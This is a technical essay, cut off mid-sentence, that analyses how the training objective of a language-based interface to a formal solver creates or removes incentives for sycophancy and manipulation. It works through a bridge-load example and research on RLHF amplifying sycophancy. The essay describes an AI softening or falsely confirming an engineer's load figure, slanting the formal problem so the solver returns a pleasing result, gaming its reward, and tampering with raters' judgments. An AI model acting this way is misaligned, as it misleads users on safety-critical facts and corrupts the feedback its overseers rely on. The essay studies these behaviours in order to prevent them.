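# How the Training Objective of a Human-Facing Interface Model Shapes Its Incentive to Manipulate

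## What an interface model does and what its training can reward

An interface model is the human-facing part of a two-part AI system. It turns a request in ordinary language into a formal problem, passes that problem to a second component, the solver, and puts the result back into words. The solver deals only with the formal problem, and its designers build it without a model of people, meaning anything it could use to predict what a person believes, wants or will approve of. Some proposals for safer AI depend on this split. A system that has learned only mathematics, science or engineering should be much worse at tricking people than one that has also learned how humans think, so designers could put most of the capability into the solver and keep the interface model comparatively weak.

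Unlike the solver, the interface model has to know about people, and it is also the component that talks to them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) find it hard to see how anyone could automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modelling humans. They also warn that a system with accurate models of people is close to one that manipulates them. Whether the interface model uses its knowledge to flatter or steer people depends partly on its training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the model to raise or lower.

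### Translation in both directions

Engineers already build systems like this, mostly to get reliable answers rather than to prevent manipulation. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a "standard division of labor" for constraint solving (finding values that satisfy a list of conditions), in which a language model only turns the problem text into a formal specification and a solver does all the search.

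*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) offers a notation for this inward step. A generation model $G$ takes a request $x$ and produces a formal text $p$. Because the model is probabilistic, $p$ is a sample, written $p \sim G(\cdot \mid x)$. The solver $S$ runs the formal text and returns $e = S(p)$, where $e$ holds whatever the solver exposes, such as error messages, a status, or computed values. The notation can be extended to the outward step, in which the interface model uses the request and the result to produce an answer $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, e)$. Here $\pi$ is the model's policy, its rule for choosing words. A designer can leave this step out. In the scheme that *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) sets out, the system either translates the solution back into natural language or outputs it directly. A bare number leaves little room for flattery,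 but the reader has to work out what it means.

The inward direction is easier to guard than the outward one. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool that pairs a language model with a symbolic engine for reasoning about arguments. The tool shows the user each new statement in its exact formal form before applying it, and the engine then computes the consequences. For the model's prose answers, the server compares every citation with the document collection and every quotation with the passages it supplied. If a draft fails, the server sends it back to the model once, and after a second failure the user gets a short notice instead. These checks catch invented quotations, but they might not catch a paragraph that quotes a source accurately and plays down what the quotation means.

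A solver's ignorance of people is a matter of degree. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer verifies every step. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones, and the prover then learned from the outcomes that Lean verified, so no person's opinion entered that reward. Before that stage, though, the prover's network had trained on roughly 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. A bad translation also matters less in AlphaProof's training than in a working interface, because a formal problem that misstates the original is still a valid exercise for the prover, whereas a user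 would get the answer to the wrong problem.

### An engineer, a bridge and nine tonnes

Suppose an engineer writes that he is sure his bridge carries 40 tonnes and asks the system to confirm it. The interface model turns his message into a structural problem with a geometry, materials and a load. The solver returns a capacity of 31 tonnes, and the interface model must then word the answer.

This set-up is close to current practice. In *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS*, Upadhyay and Reinhart (2026) restrict a language model to the front end of a structural simulator. The model parses the user's prompt into a structured specification and writes geometry code for shapes outside a catalogue, but has no role in the numerical core. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*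 (2026) splits the front end into one stage that derives the engineering data from the user's input and another that writes scripts for particular software packages.

The interface model can word the result in several ways. It can report that the analysis gives 31 tonnes, nine below the engineer's figure, and name the assumption that accounts for most of the gap. It can say that his estimate is about right and that the analysis, being conservative, gives a somewhat lower figure. Or it can confirm his figure of 40. The second wording may contain no false number, but the engineer could still put up a 40-tonne sign after reading it. The interface model can also influence the result earlier and less visibly, when it writes the formal problem. If it picks a generous value for the strength of the steel, the solver may correctly return 40 for that problem, and the interface model will then be reporting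 the solver's output faithfully.

An interface model's knowledge of people, its ability to influence them, and what its training rewards are distinct but easy to confuse. The model may know, for instance, that someone who writes "I am sure" will probably not enjoy a correction. It can influence the engineer because he reads its answer and may act on it. The question about reward is whether training gave higher scores to answers that exploited the knowledge to exert the influence. A program that labels customer emails as angry or calm has some knowledge of people but almost no influence over the senders. The solver has no knowledge of the engineer, yet its bare figure of 31 may change his mind. Training can also reward soothing answers long before the model has a developed picture of its readers, because the model can find those answers by trial and error.

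### Sycophancy, persuasion, manipulation

Sycophancy means endorsing what a person believes or wants to hear even though it is inaccurate or unsound. Confirming the 40 tonnes is a clear example. Persuasion means changing what a person believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means, so an answer that convinces the engineer of the 31 with good reasons is also persuasion. Manipulation is influence that exploits a person's weaknesses or ignorance, typically without their awareness. It does not require a lie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells another person about real recent crashes to keep them off a plane.

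Carroll and colleagues use "persuasion" more narrowly, for influence that a person is aware of and meaningfully assents to. They call it "coercion" when the person is aware of the influence but does not assent. The broader sense of "persuasion" is more convenient for interpreting experiments, because we cannot tell from a measured shift in belief alone how fair the means were.

Their own account of manipulation has four criteria. Informally, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would increase its reward or decrease its loss during training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, a criterion meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Harm is the hardest to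 define, because any line between harmful and beneficial influence involves a value judgment. One standard they discuss is whether the person would have been better off, on balance, had the action never happened.

The criteria need different kinds of evidence when applied to the soothing middle wording. Covertness depends on whether the engineer notices the slant, and harm depends on whether the bridge fails. Intent depends on what goes on inside the model, and Carroll and colleagues report no consensus on how to measure it. Incentive depends on the training set-up, which a designer can examine before the model has answered anybody.

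A system with an incentive to manipulate may not act on it, because it lacks the data, training or capacity. In principle, even a randomly initialised system with no such incentive could manipulate someone by luck. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. They add that the incentive is weaker when a system has little effect on people, because it gains little from trying to change them, and stronger when it optimises over many steps, because it has more opportunities than a system that acts once.

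### Control incentives and how to find them

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem that can be used to identify such incentives. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) use squares for decisions, circles for other events or facts, and diamonds for utilities, the quantities whose sum the agent maximises. A solid arrow shows causal influence, and a dotted arrow into a square shows information available when the agent decides. The arrows never form a loop.

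A model has a control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable could raise its score under the objective. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) breaks this into two conditions: the decision-maker would gain from setting the variable at will, and their decision can affect it. For example, suppose a lecturer who cares about test results is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Class attendance meets both conditions, but student illness meets only the first, because she would like her students to be healthy but cannot make them so by posting a video.

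The exact definition comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. Let $X$ be the variable, $U$ the total utility, $o$ the information available at the decision, and $\pi^*$ an optimal policy, one with the highest expected utility. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o].$$

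Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have taken under decision $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would follow if $X$ took that value while the decision influenced everything else as it actually did. If the two sides differ, the decision's effect on $X$ matters to the score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. The test does not measure the incentive's strength, and it ignores side effects. If every optimal policy changes $X$ but no path leads from $X$ to a utility, there is no control incentive on $X$.

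In the diagram for the bridge, the bridge's true capacity and the engineer's prior belief (40 tonnes) are circles, which the interface model cannot influence. An arrow runs from the true capacity to the solver's result, and another from the prior belief to the engineer's message. Dotted arrows run from the result and the message to the only square, the wording of the answer. The wording and the prior belief both have arrows to the engineer's belief after reading. The last node, his rating of the answer, has arrows from the wording, because he may value clarity or a pleasant tone; from his prior belief, because he may mark down whatever contradicts it; and from his belief after reading, because an answer that has convinced him will look correct to him. The true capacity affects the rating only through the result and the wording, unless somebody checks the figure or he rates the answer only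 after a heavy lorry has crossed.

If the rating is the utility, the path wording → belief after reading → rating satisfies the test, so the diagram allows a control incentive on the engineer's belief after reading. No path runs from the wording to his prior belief, so there can be no control incentive on that belief. The prior belief can still affect the best answer through what Everitt and colleagues call a response incentive, which exists on a variable when every optimal policy responds to it. This distinction separates two of the terms above fairly cleanly. Confirming the 40 because the engineer wrote 40 is a response to a belief he already held, and it can earn a good rating without changing his mind. Manipulation has to work through his belief after reading, or through some other state of his that the answer can alter. Responding to a prior belief is not wrong in itself, since an honest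 answer that explains the nine-tonne gap also responds to it.

Changing what a system is rewarded for changes its incentives, even when its power to influence people stays the same. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a recommender system that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which in turn change the clicks, so the system has a control incentive on those opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose instead rewarding the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. An engineer's belief is a natural candidate for similar protection, as part of what *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) calls "delicate state".

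All this depends on drawing the right diagram, and Carroll and colleagues caution that the correct nodes and arrows for a real training set-up are often ambiguous. In the bridge diagram, for example, whether to give "belief" and "mood" separate nodes is a judgment call. As of 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied these diagrams to language models.

### Three objectives

In the formulas below, $c$ is the interface model's input (for the outward step, the request together with the solver's result), $y$ is the text it produces, and $\theta$ are its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability that the model produces $y$ when given $c$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid c)$.

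Supervised training on translation pairs, each an input with the fixed output that the model should produce for it, raises the log-likelihood of those outputs:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i^* \mid c_i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $c_i$ is the input of pair $i$, and $y_i^*$ is its target. The logarithm penalizes low probabilities heavily. A target to which the model gives probability 0.5 contributes about −0.7, while one given 0.01 contributes about −4.6. The same formula applies to the inward step, with the request as input and a formal problem as target.

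The formula does not specify who wrote the targets or why. If the writer of a target softened 31 tonnes into "close to your estimate", training raises the probability of softening. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating human text that contains it, which is why they look at the whole training set-up and not the objective alone. The formula also has no term for how bad a departure from the target is, so probability given to a harmless paraphrase counts the same as probability given to a wrong tonnage. Finally, it does not determine how the model will respond to requests unlike any in the pairs.

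Approval-based reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely the more a rater approves of them, has no fixed target. The model writes its own answers and training raises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\left[\, r(c,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c)}{\pi_0(y \mid c)} \right].$$

The expectation is over inputs $c$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ sampled from the current model. The reward $r(c,y)$ is the score that a rater gives the answer, or that a reward model (a model trained on raters' judgments) predicts the rater would give. $\pi_0$ is the starting model, before this stage of training. On average, the logarithmic term equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current model has moved from the starting one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. With $\beta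 = 0.1$, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model is penalized by about 0.23 units of reward.

Most of what matters here depends on $r$, which the formula does not specify. The rater could be the engineer himself, a contractor who compares pairs of answers, or another model. The rater may or may not see the solver's 31, and may score the answer immediately or after an inspection. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point whether or not the starting model already flatters. Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways in which high reward can diverge from what the user needs. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward; in reward tampering, it changes the process. Telling a confident engineer what he already thinks would be gaming. Changing his judgment so that he gives higher scores would be a form of tampering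 they call feedback tampering.

A myopic objective limits how far ahead the reward reaches. Reinforcement learning normally maximises reward summed over a whole episode, which one can write from step $t$ onwards as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k R_{t+k},$$

where $R_{t+k}$ is the reward received $k$ steps later, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The myopic version sets $\gamma$ to zero (with $0^0$ read as 1), so that only the current reward remains:

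$$M_t = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t, a_t].$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, including the conversation so far, and $a_t$ is the reply. Suppose a plain answer would earn 6 from the engineer today and 6 tomorrow, and an answer that builds his trust would earn 5 today and 9 tomorrow. The trust-building answer has the higher undiscounted sum, 14 to 12, but the plain answer scores higher under the myopic objective, 6 to 5.

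$R_t$ could measure a rater's approval or the match with a fixed target, so myopia can be combined with either of the other objectives. A step might be one word, one reply or an entire conversation, and any influence within a step still counts towards the score. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender cannot addict anyone in a single step, but they also think it plausible that some of the clickbait and angry content on social media spread because it increased the reward within a single step.

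## The case that training on approval creates pressure to please

The argument against using approval as a training signal is that raters tend to like replies that agree with the user, and training makes a reply more likely the more raters like it. A model that can work out what the user believes can agree with him more exactly, so this training leads it to use its knowledge of people to flatter them, even if no developer or rater wanted flattery. The claim about training has been proved, at least for an idealised version of it, but the claim that raters prefer agreement is empirical, and the evidence is too mixed to fully support the argument.

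### From comparisons to a reward

Raters seldom write down the reward $r(c,y)$ themselves. Usually a rater sees two replies to the same input and picks the better one, and developers fit a reward model to many thousands of such choices. The common Bradley–Terry method assumes that the chance of choosing reply $y$ over reply $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,y) - r(c,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

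Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Equal rewards correspond to an even split, a gap of 1 to a 73% preference, and a gap of 2 to 88%. If raters choose "your estimate is about right" over "31 tonnes, nine below your figure" 73% of the time, the soothing answer gets a reward 1 higher. The fitted model has no record of why the raters chose it. They may have misjudged the bridge or just liked the tone.

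That raters' choices contain a taste for agreement was a conjecture until Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in the data. They sampled 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice from the labels:

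$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is $+1$, $0$ or $-1$ depending on which reply has more of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance of a reply being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthfulness, so the problem arises when a reply cannot both be truthful and match the user's beliefs.

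Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test replies that corrected the user against replies that agreed with them. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure partly reflects a preference for fuller answers, because the bare corrections explained nothing. When the correction also said why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the corrections with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic replies were unusually polished, since the experimenters picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts.

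### Reweighting the starting model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with a reward like this. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for approval-based training with human raters.) They begin with the approval objective $J(\theta)$ given above and ask which policy would maximise it if the model could represent any distribution over replies. Write $\kappa = 1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is still the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best policy is then

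$$\pi^*(y \mid c) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid c)\, e^{\kappa r(c,y)}}{Z_c}, \qquad Z_c = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{\kappa r(c,y)}\big].$$

Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by its exponentiated reward, and $Z_c$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. The number $\kappa$ is the optimisation pressure: the weaker the penalty, the harder training pushes towards high reward. (The paper itself uses the letter $\beta$ for this pressure.)

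Now let $g(c,y)$ be any bounded measure of how a reply behaves. Its average under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\kappa r}]/Z_c$. Subtracting its average under the starting model leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, e^{\kappa r}\big)}{Z_c}.$$

A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exponentiated reward across the starting model's replies. Nothing in the proof is specific to agreement, so $g$ could instead measure whether a reply omits a warning or leaves the engineer more confident than the analysis warrants. This makes the argument worrying for manipulation as well as flattery, although the paper's experiments cover only agreement.

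For sycophancy, let $A(c,y)$ be 1 if the reply endorses a false belief in the request and 0 if it corrects the belief. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing replies under the starting model, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{\kappa r}$ among agreeing and correcting replies. The theorem then takes a two-group form, in which $p^*$ is the share of agreeing replies after training:

$$p^* = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}, \qquad p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_c}.$$

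Suppose that 30% of the starting model's replies to the engineer confirm his figure of 40 tonnes and the rest correct it, and that the reward is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction. At pressure 1, each agreeing reply has a weight of $e \approx 2.72$ and each correcting reply a weight of 1. The agreeing replies have a total weight of $0.3 \times 2.72 \approx 0.82$ and the correcting replies 0.70, so agreement rises to about 54%. At pressure 2, each agreeing reply has a weight of 7.39, and agreement reaches 76%.

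| Starting share of agreeing replies | Reply with the extra unit of reward | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Agreeing | 54% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | Agreeing | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 30% | Correcting | 14% | 5.5% | under 0.1% |

A model that starts with a 1% chance of agreeing with the false belief changes little at low pressure, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge is little affected. But this protection weakens as pressure rises, because the odds of agreement grow by a factor of $e^{\kappa}$ for each unit of reward gap. The penalty weight of 0.1 used as an example earlier corresponds to a pressure of 10. Only a model that never agrees with the false belief is safe at every pressure.

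The model's knowledge of people comes from the starting model, $\pi_0$, and this kind of training selects among replies that $\pi_0$ can already produce. A model that can tell from "I am sure" which figure the engineer is hoping for can produce many replies that suit him, and training then favors those that please most. Without that ability, the model would agree with him only by accident.

When the pressure is weak, $e^{\kappa r}$ is close to $1 + \kappa r$, and the shift is approximately $\kappa\, p(1-p)$ times the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. When the pressure is strong, rare replies with very high rewards can outweigh the averages. For example, if one correcting reply in a hundred explains the nine-tonne gap so well that it earns 3, while the other corrections still earn 0 and every agreeing reply earns 1, the mean gap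 still favours agreement. Agreement rises from 30% to 49% at pressure 1, but at pressure 3 it falls below 10%, because the excellent corrections now make up most of the replies. A few flattering replies with very high rewards could increase agreement in the same way.

### Tracing the gap to the raters

The mean reward gap has to come from somewhere, and with a reward model fitted to comparisons it can only come from mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees and the other corrects. Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' bias on such pairs as

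$$B(c) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid c)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid c)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ is an agreeing reply and $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the starting model. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry assumption and data are unlimited, the mean reward gap equals $B(c)$. Under weak pressure, then, sycophancy on a prompt rises if the raters' average log-odds favour agreement and falls if they favour correction.

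Training can make a model less sycophantic even when agreement wins most of the comparisons in the preference data. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so blatant that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak training pressure would make the model slightly less sycophantic. An auditor of preference data would therefore have to check how heavily the blatant cases lose, as well as how often agreement wins.

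Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the paper gives an example in which $B(c)$ is positive but the fitted reward gap is negative. It also proves that if all the relevant probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's predictions on mixed pairs are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, the gap is at least $B(c) - \varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of two percentage points, any bias above 0.22 (roughly a 56% preference) guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement.

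None of this explains why raters would prefer agreement. They may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. The paper conjectures that the bias is worst when users rate answers to their own questions.

### Measured tilt and best-of-N selection

Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in existing reward models. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in versions that put pressure on the model. In some, the user suggests an answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat, but says he isn't sure. In others, he challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored every reply.

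The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly larger for the "Are you sure?" challenges and similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The questions had checkable answers, so one might expect a reward model to score the correction higher nearly every time.

The number is rough because the instruction to support the user may also have made the replies warmer or more assertive. The experiment did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so some of the tilt may be a preference for style. One prompt template has the user suggest the correct answer, so agreeing is not an error. One sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour, where agreeing is hardly an error either. The prompts also contain inserted beliefs, so the 30 to 40% is not an estimate of how often real conversations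 go wrong.

Those reward models were small and public, and companies often train on larger private ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including the leader of a standard public ranking, and found that sycophancy persisted. This makes it less likely that only weak reward models have the bias.

To test whether the tilt predicts behaviour, Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N selection, which applies pressure without any training. The system draws $N$ replies from the starting model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest scorer. The covariance theorem has a counterpart here:

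$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of } N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big),$$

where $U(y)$ is the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than $y$. With 30% agreeing replies and a reward that always ranks them first, the best of four agrees whenever at least one of the four does, which happens $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$ of the time. The size of the reward gap makes no difference, since only the ranking counts. An advantage of 0.01 for agreement would have the same effect as an advantage of 1.

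The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the measured tilt. As $N$ grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic where the tilt favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This is partly true by construction, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the replies. Still, the result shows that a tilt measured on staged replies from one model carries over to the ordinary replies of another, which was not guaranteed. The evidence from actual training is weaker. A publicly available model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, but this is only one pair of models.

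The theorem is exact only for the ideal policy $\pi^*$. Real training has limited data and computation, and may stop well short of that policy or exploit flaws in the reward model that the analysis leaves out.

### How strongly raters favour agreement

By the same theorem, pressure lowers sycophancy wherever raters reward correction. In the bottom row of the table above, where the correcting reply earns the extra unit of reward, agreement falls from 30% to 14% at pressure 1. Pressure amplifies a bias already in the reward rather than creating one. The 30 to 40% figure therefore also means that these reward models would have pushed a model towards the truth on most of the tested prompts.

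Whether training raises sycophancy overall therefore depends on the mix of prompts and on where the model starts. Suppose that 35% of prompts have a reward gap of 1 in favour of agreement, the rest have a gap of 1 in favour of correction, and the model starts at 30% agreement on all of them. Overall agreement falls slightly, to 28%, at pressure 1 and returns to 30% at pressure 2. Under very strong pressure it approaches 35%, because the model gives the reply the reward favours on each prompt. At that point, a model that started at 10% would be more sycophantic than before training, and one that started at 50% would be less sycophantic.

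This may be why early results were mixed. When Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N selection with the Claude 2 reward model, responses became less likely to bend a factual answer to the user's belief or repeat the user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat the user's mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before that training began. When the text that the reward model scored included an explicit request for truthful answers, best-of-N selection consistently produced less sycophantic responses, so even a small change in what the rater attends to affects sycophancy.

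The most direct recent test of the claim about raters is *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which graded how far each reply in three sets of human comparisons validated the user and whether the user's claim warranted that validation. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries compared replies. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with correct factual claims.

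The data sets differ most on the cases that matter here, which are moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. For these claims, raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but disfavoured it by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They audited only the labels and did not train models on these comparisons.

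Defenders of the argument can reply that a weak bias is enough, because optimisation pressure multiplies it. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, which taken alone would correspond to a reward gap of about 0.36. That gap raises agreement from 30% to 38% at pressure 1 and to 94% at pressure 10. The calculation favours the argument, since it applies the average margin to false beliefs, and the margin for invalid moral claims in this data set was much smaller. But it does show that a reward model that looks nearly neutral in an audit can still do damage under hard optimisation.

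Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw growth of this kind in a training experiment that used a language model as the rater. They chose 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judging model favour sycophancy. Another model, whose instructions didn't mention sycophancy, wrote the marking criteria for each value. Its criteria for social harmony still rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on criteria that emphasised each value and others on criteria that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group endorsed unwarranted claims 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps the difference was 2.95 points (39.9% against 36.9%), and all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. The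 effect is modest, given that the values were picked to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, makes a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Cheng argues that asking raters "which is better?" reduces too many considerations to one choice, that agreement with the user still comes through as a surface sign of quality, and that no amount of preference data can therefore remove sycophancy. Cheng would instead ask raters what is wrong with a reply. But comparisons can reflect a preference for correction, as most of the prompts in the reward-model measurements show, and the Community Alignment raters slightly preferred less validation for invalid moral claims. Raters listing errors would catch a false "40 tonnes" but might miss "about right", which states no false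 number.

### A penalty on agreement

If a developer cannot get unbiased raters, another option is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary trained one, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training reaches it if the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies to prompts that contain a false belief:

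$$r_{\text{corr}}(c,y) = r(c,y) - \lambda(c)\,A(c,y), \qquad \lambda(c) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the bridge example $m_1/m_0 = e^{\kappa}$, so the penalty is 1. This cancels the extra reward for agreement and keeps the share at its initial 30%, but does not lower it. Where the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a version with one shared value, which holds agreement steady only on average.

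Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this kind. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to score a reply's sycophancy from the reward model's internal activations, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then requested feedback on 300 poems and measured how much its tone depended on whether the user had said he liked the poem. Under best-of-$N$ selection, increasing $N$ to 32 made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward and less with the corrected reward. This was a limited test of the probe, because choosing among 32 replies applies less optimization pressure than a full course of reinforcement learning. They also note that probes can be brittle.

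The penalty works only if the detector $A$ recognises endorsement even when the wording is soft, and something else establishes that the belief is false. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes sycophancy that shows in stock phrases such as "you're right that" from sycophancy in a model's internal representations. A detector that caught only the phrases would miss the soothing answer about the bridge. Training against it would make such answers more common, because they would still please the rater but escape the penalty. Results from Fein and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a simple detector would be enough. They reduced reward models' biases about length, expressed uncertainty and the position of an answer by deleting a few directions from the models' internal representations, but sycophancy was hard to reduce this way.

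A penalty could also suppress agreement that is warranted. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that when a model gives in to a user's false claim, the fault is often in a useful ability to revise answers in light of new information. The four recent models they tested also adopted false claims from other sources, and did so more often when the source looked reliable. The models deferred to the user about as much when told that only a private grader would see the answer. This counts against the view that a model works out who will see its answer and tries to please them. Approval training could still have caused the deference by building a habit that doesn't depend on the audience.

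In the same experiments, models that resisted the user also tended to resist better evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, but when a credible source made the same suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. For half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates. An interface model trained with a crude penalty for agreement might likewise stick to its formal problem when the engineer correctly points out that it has assumed the wrong grade of steel.

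## The case that training on translation pairs removes that pressure

When a model trains on translation pairs, the target for each input exists before the model answers. Nobody rates the answer, so the model can't earn a higher score by flattering someone. This argument is good as long as the targets are fixed. Its weak points are where the targets come from and how the model behaves on questions that the people who wrote the targets would have got wrong.

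### No answer can change the target

Suppose the input of a training pair is the engineer's message and the solver's result of 31 tonnes, and the target is "The analysis gives 31 tonnes, nine below your figure." In the causal influence diagram for this training, arrows run to the score from the model's wording and from the target. An arrow may also run from the wording to the engineer's belief, since he could read it one day, but none runs from his belief to the score. By the path test that Everitt and colleagues proved, the diagram allows no control incentive on his belief, mood or any other state.

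The gradients, which give the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, make the same point. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and writing $J_0$ for what remains of the approval objective, they are

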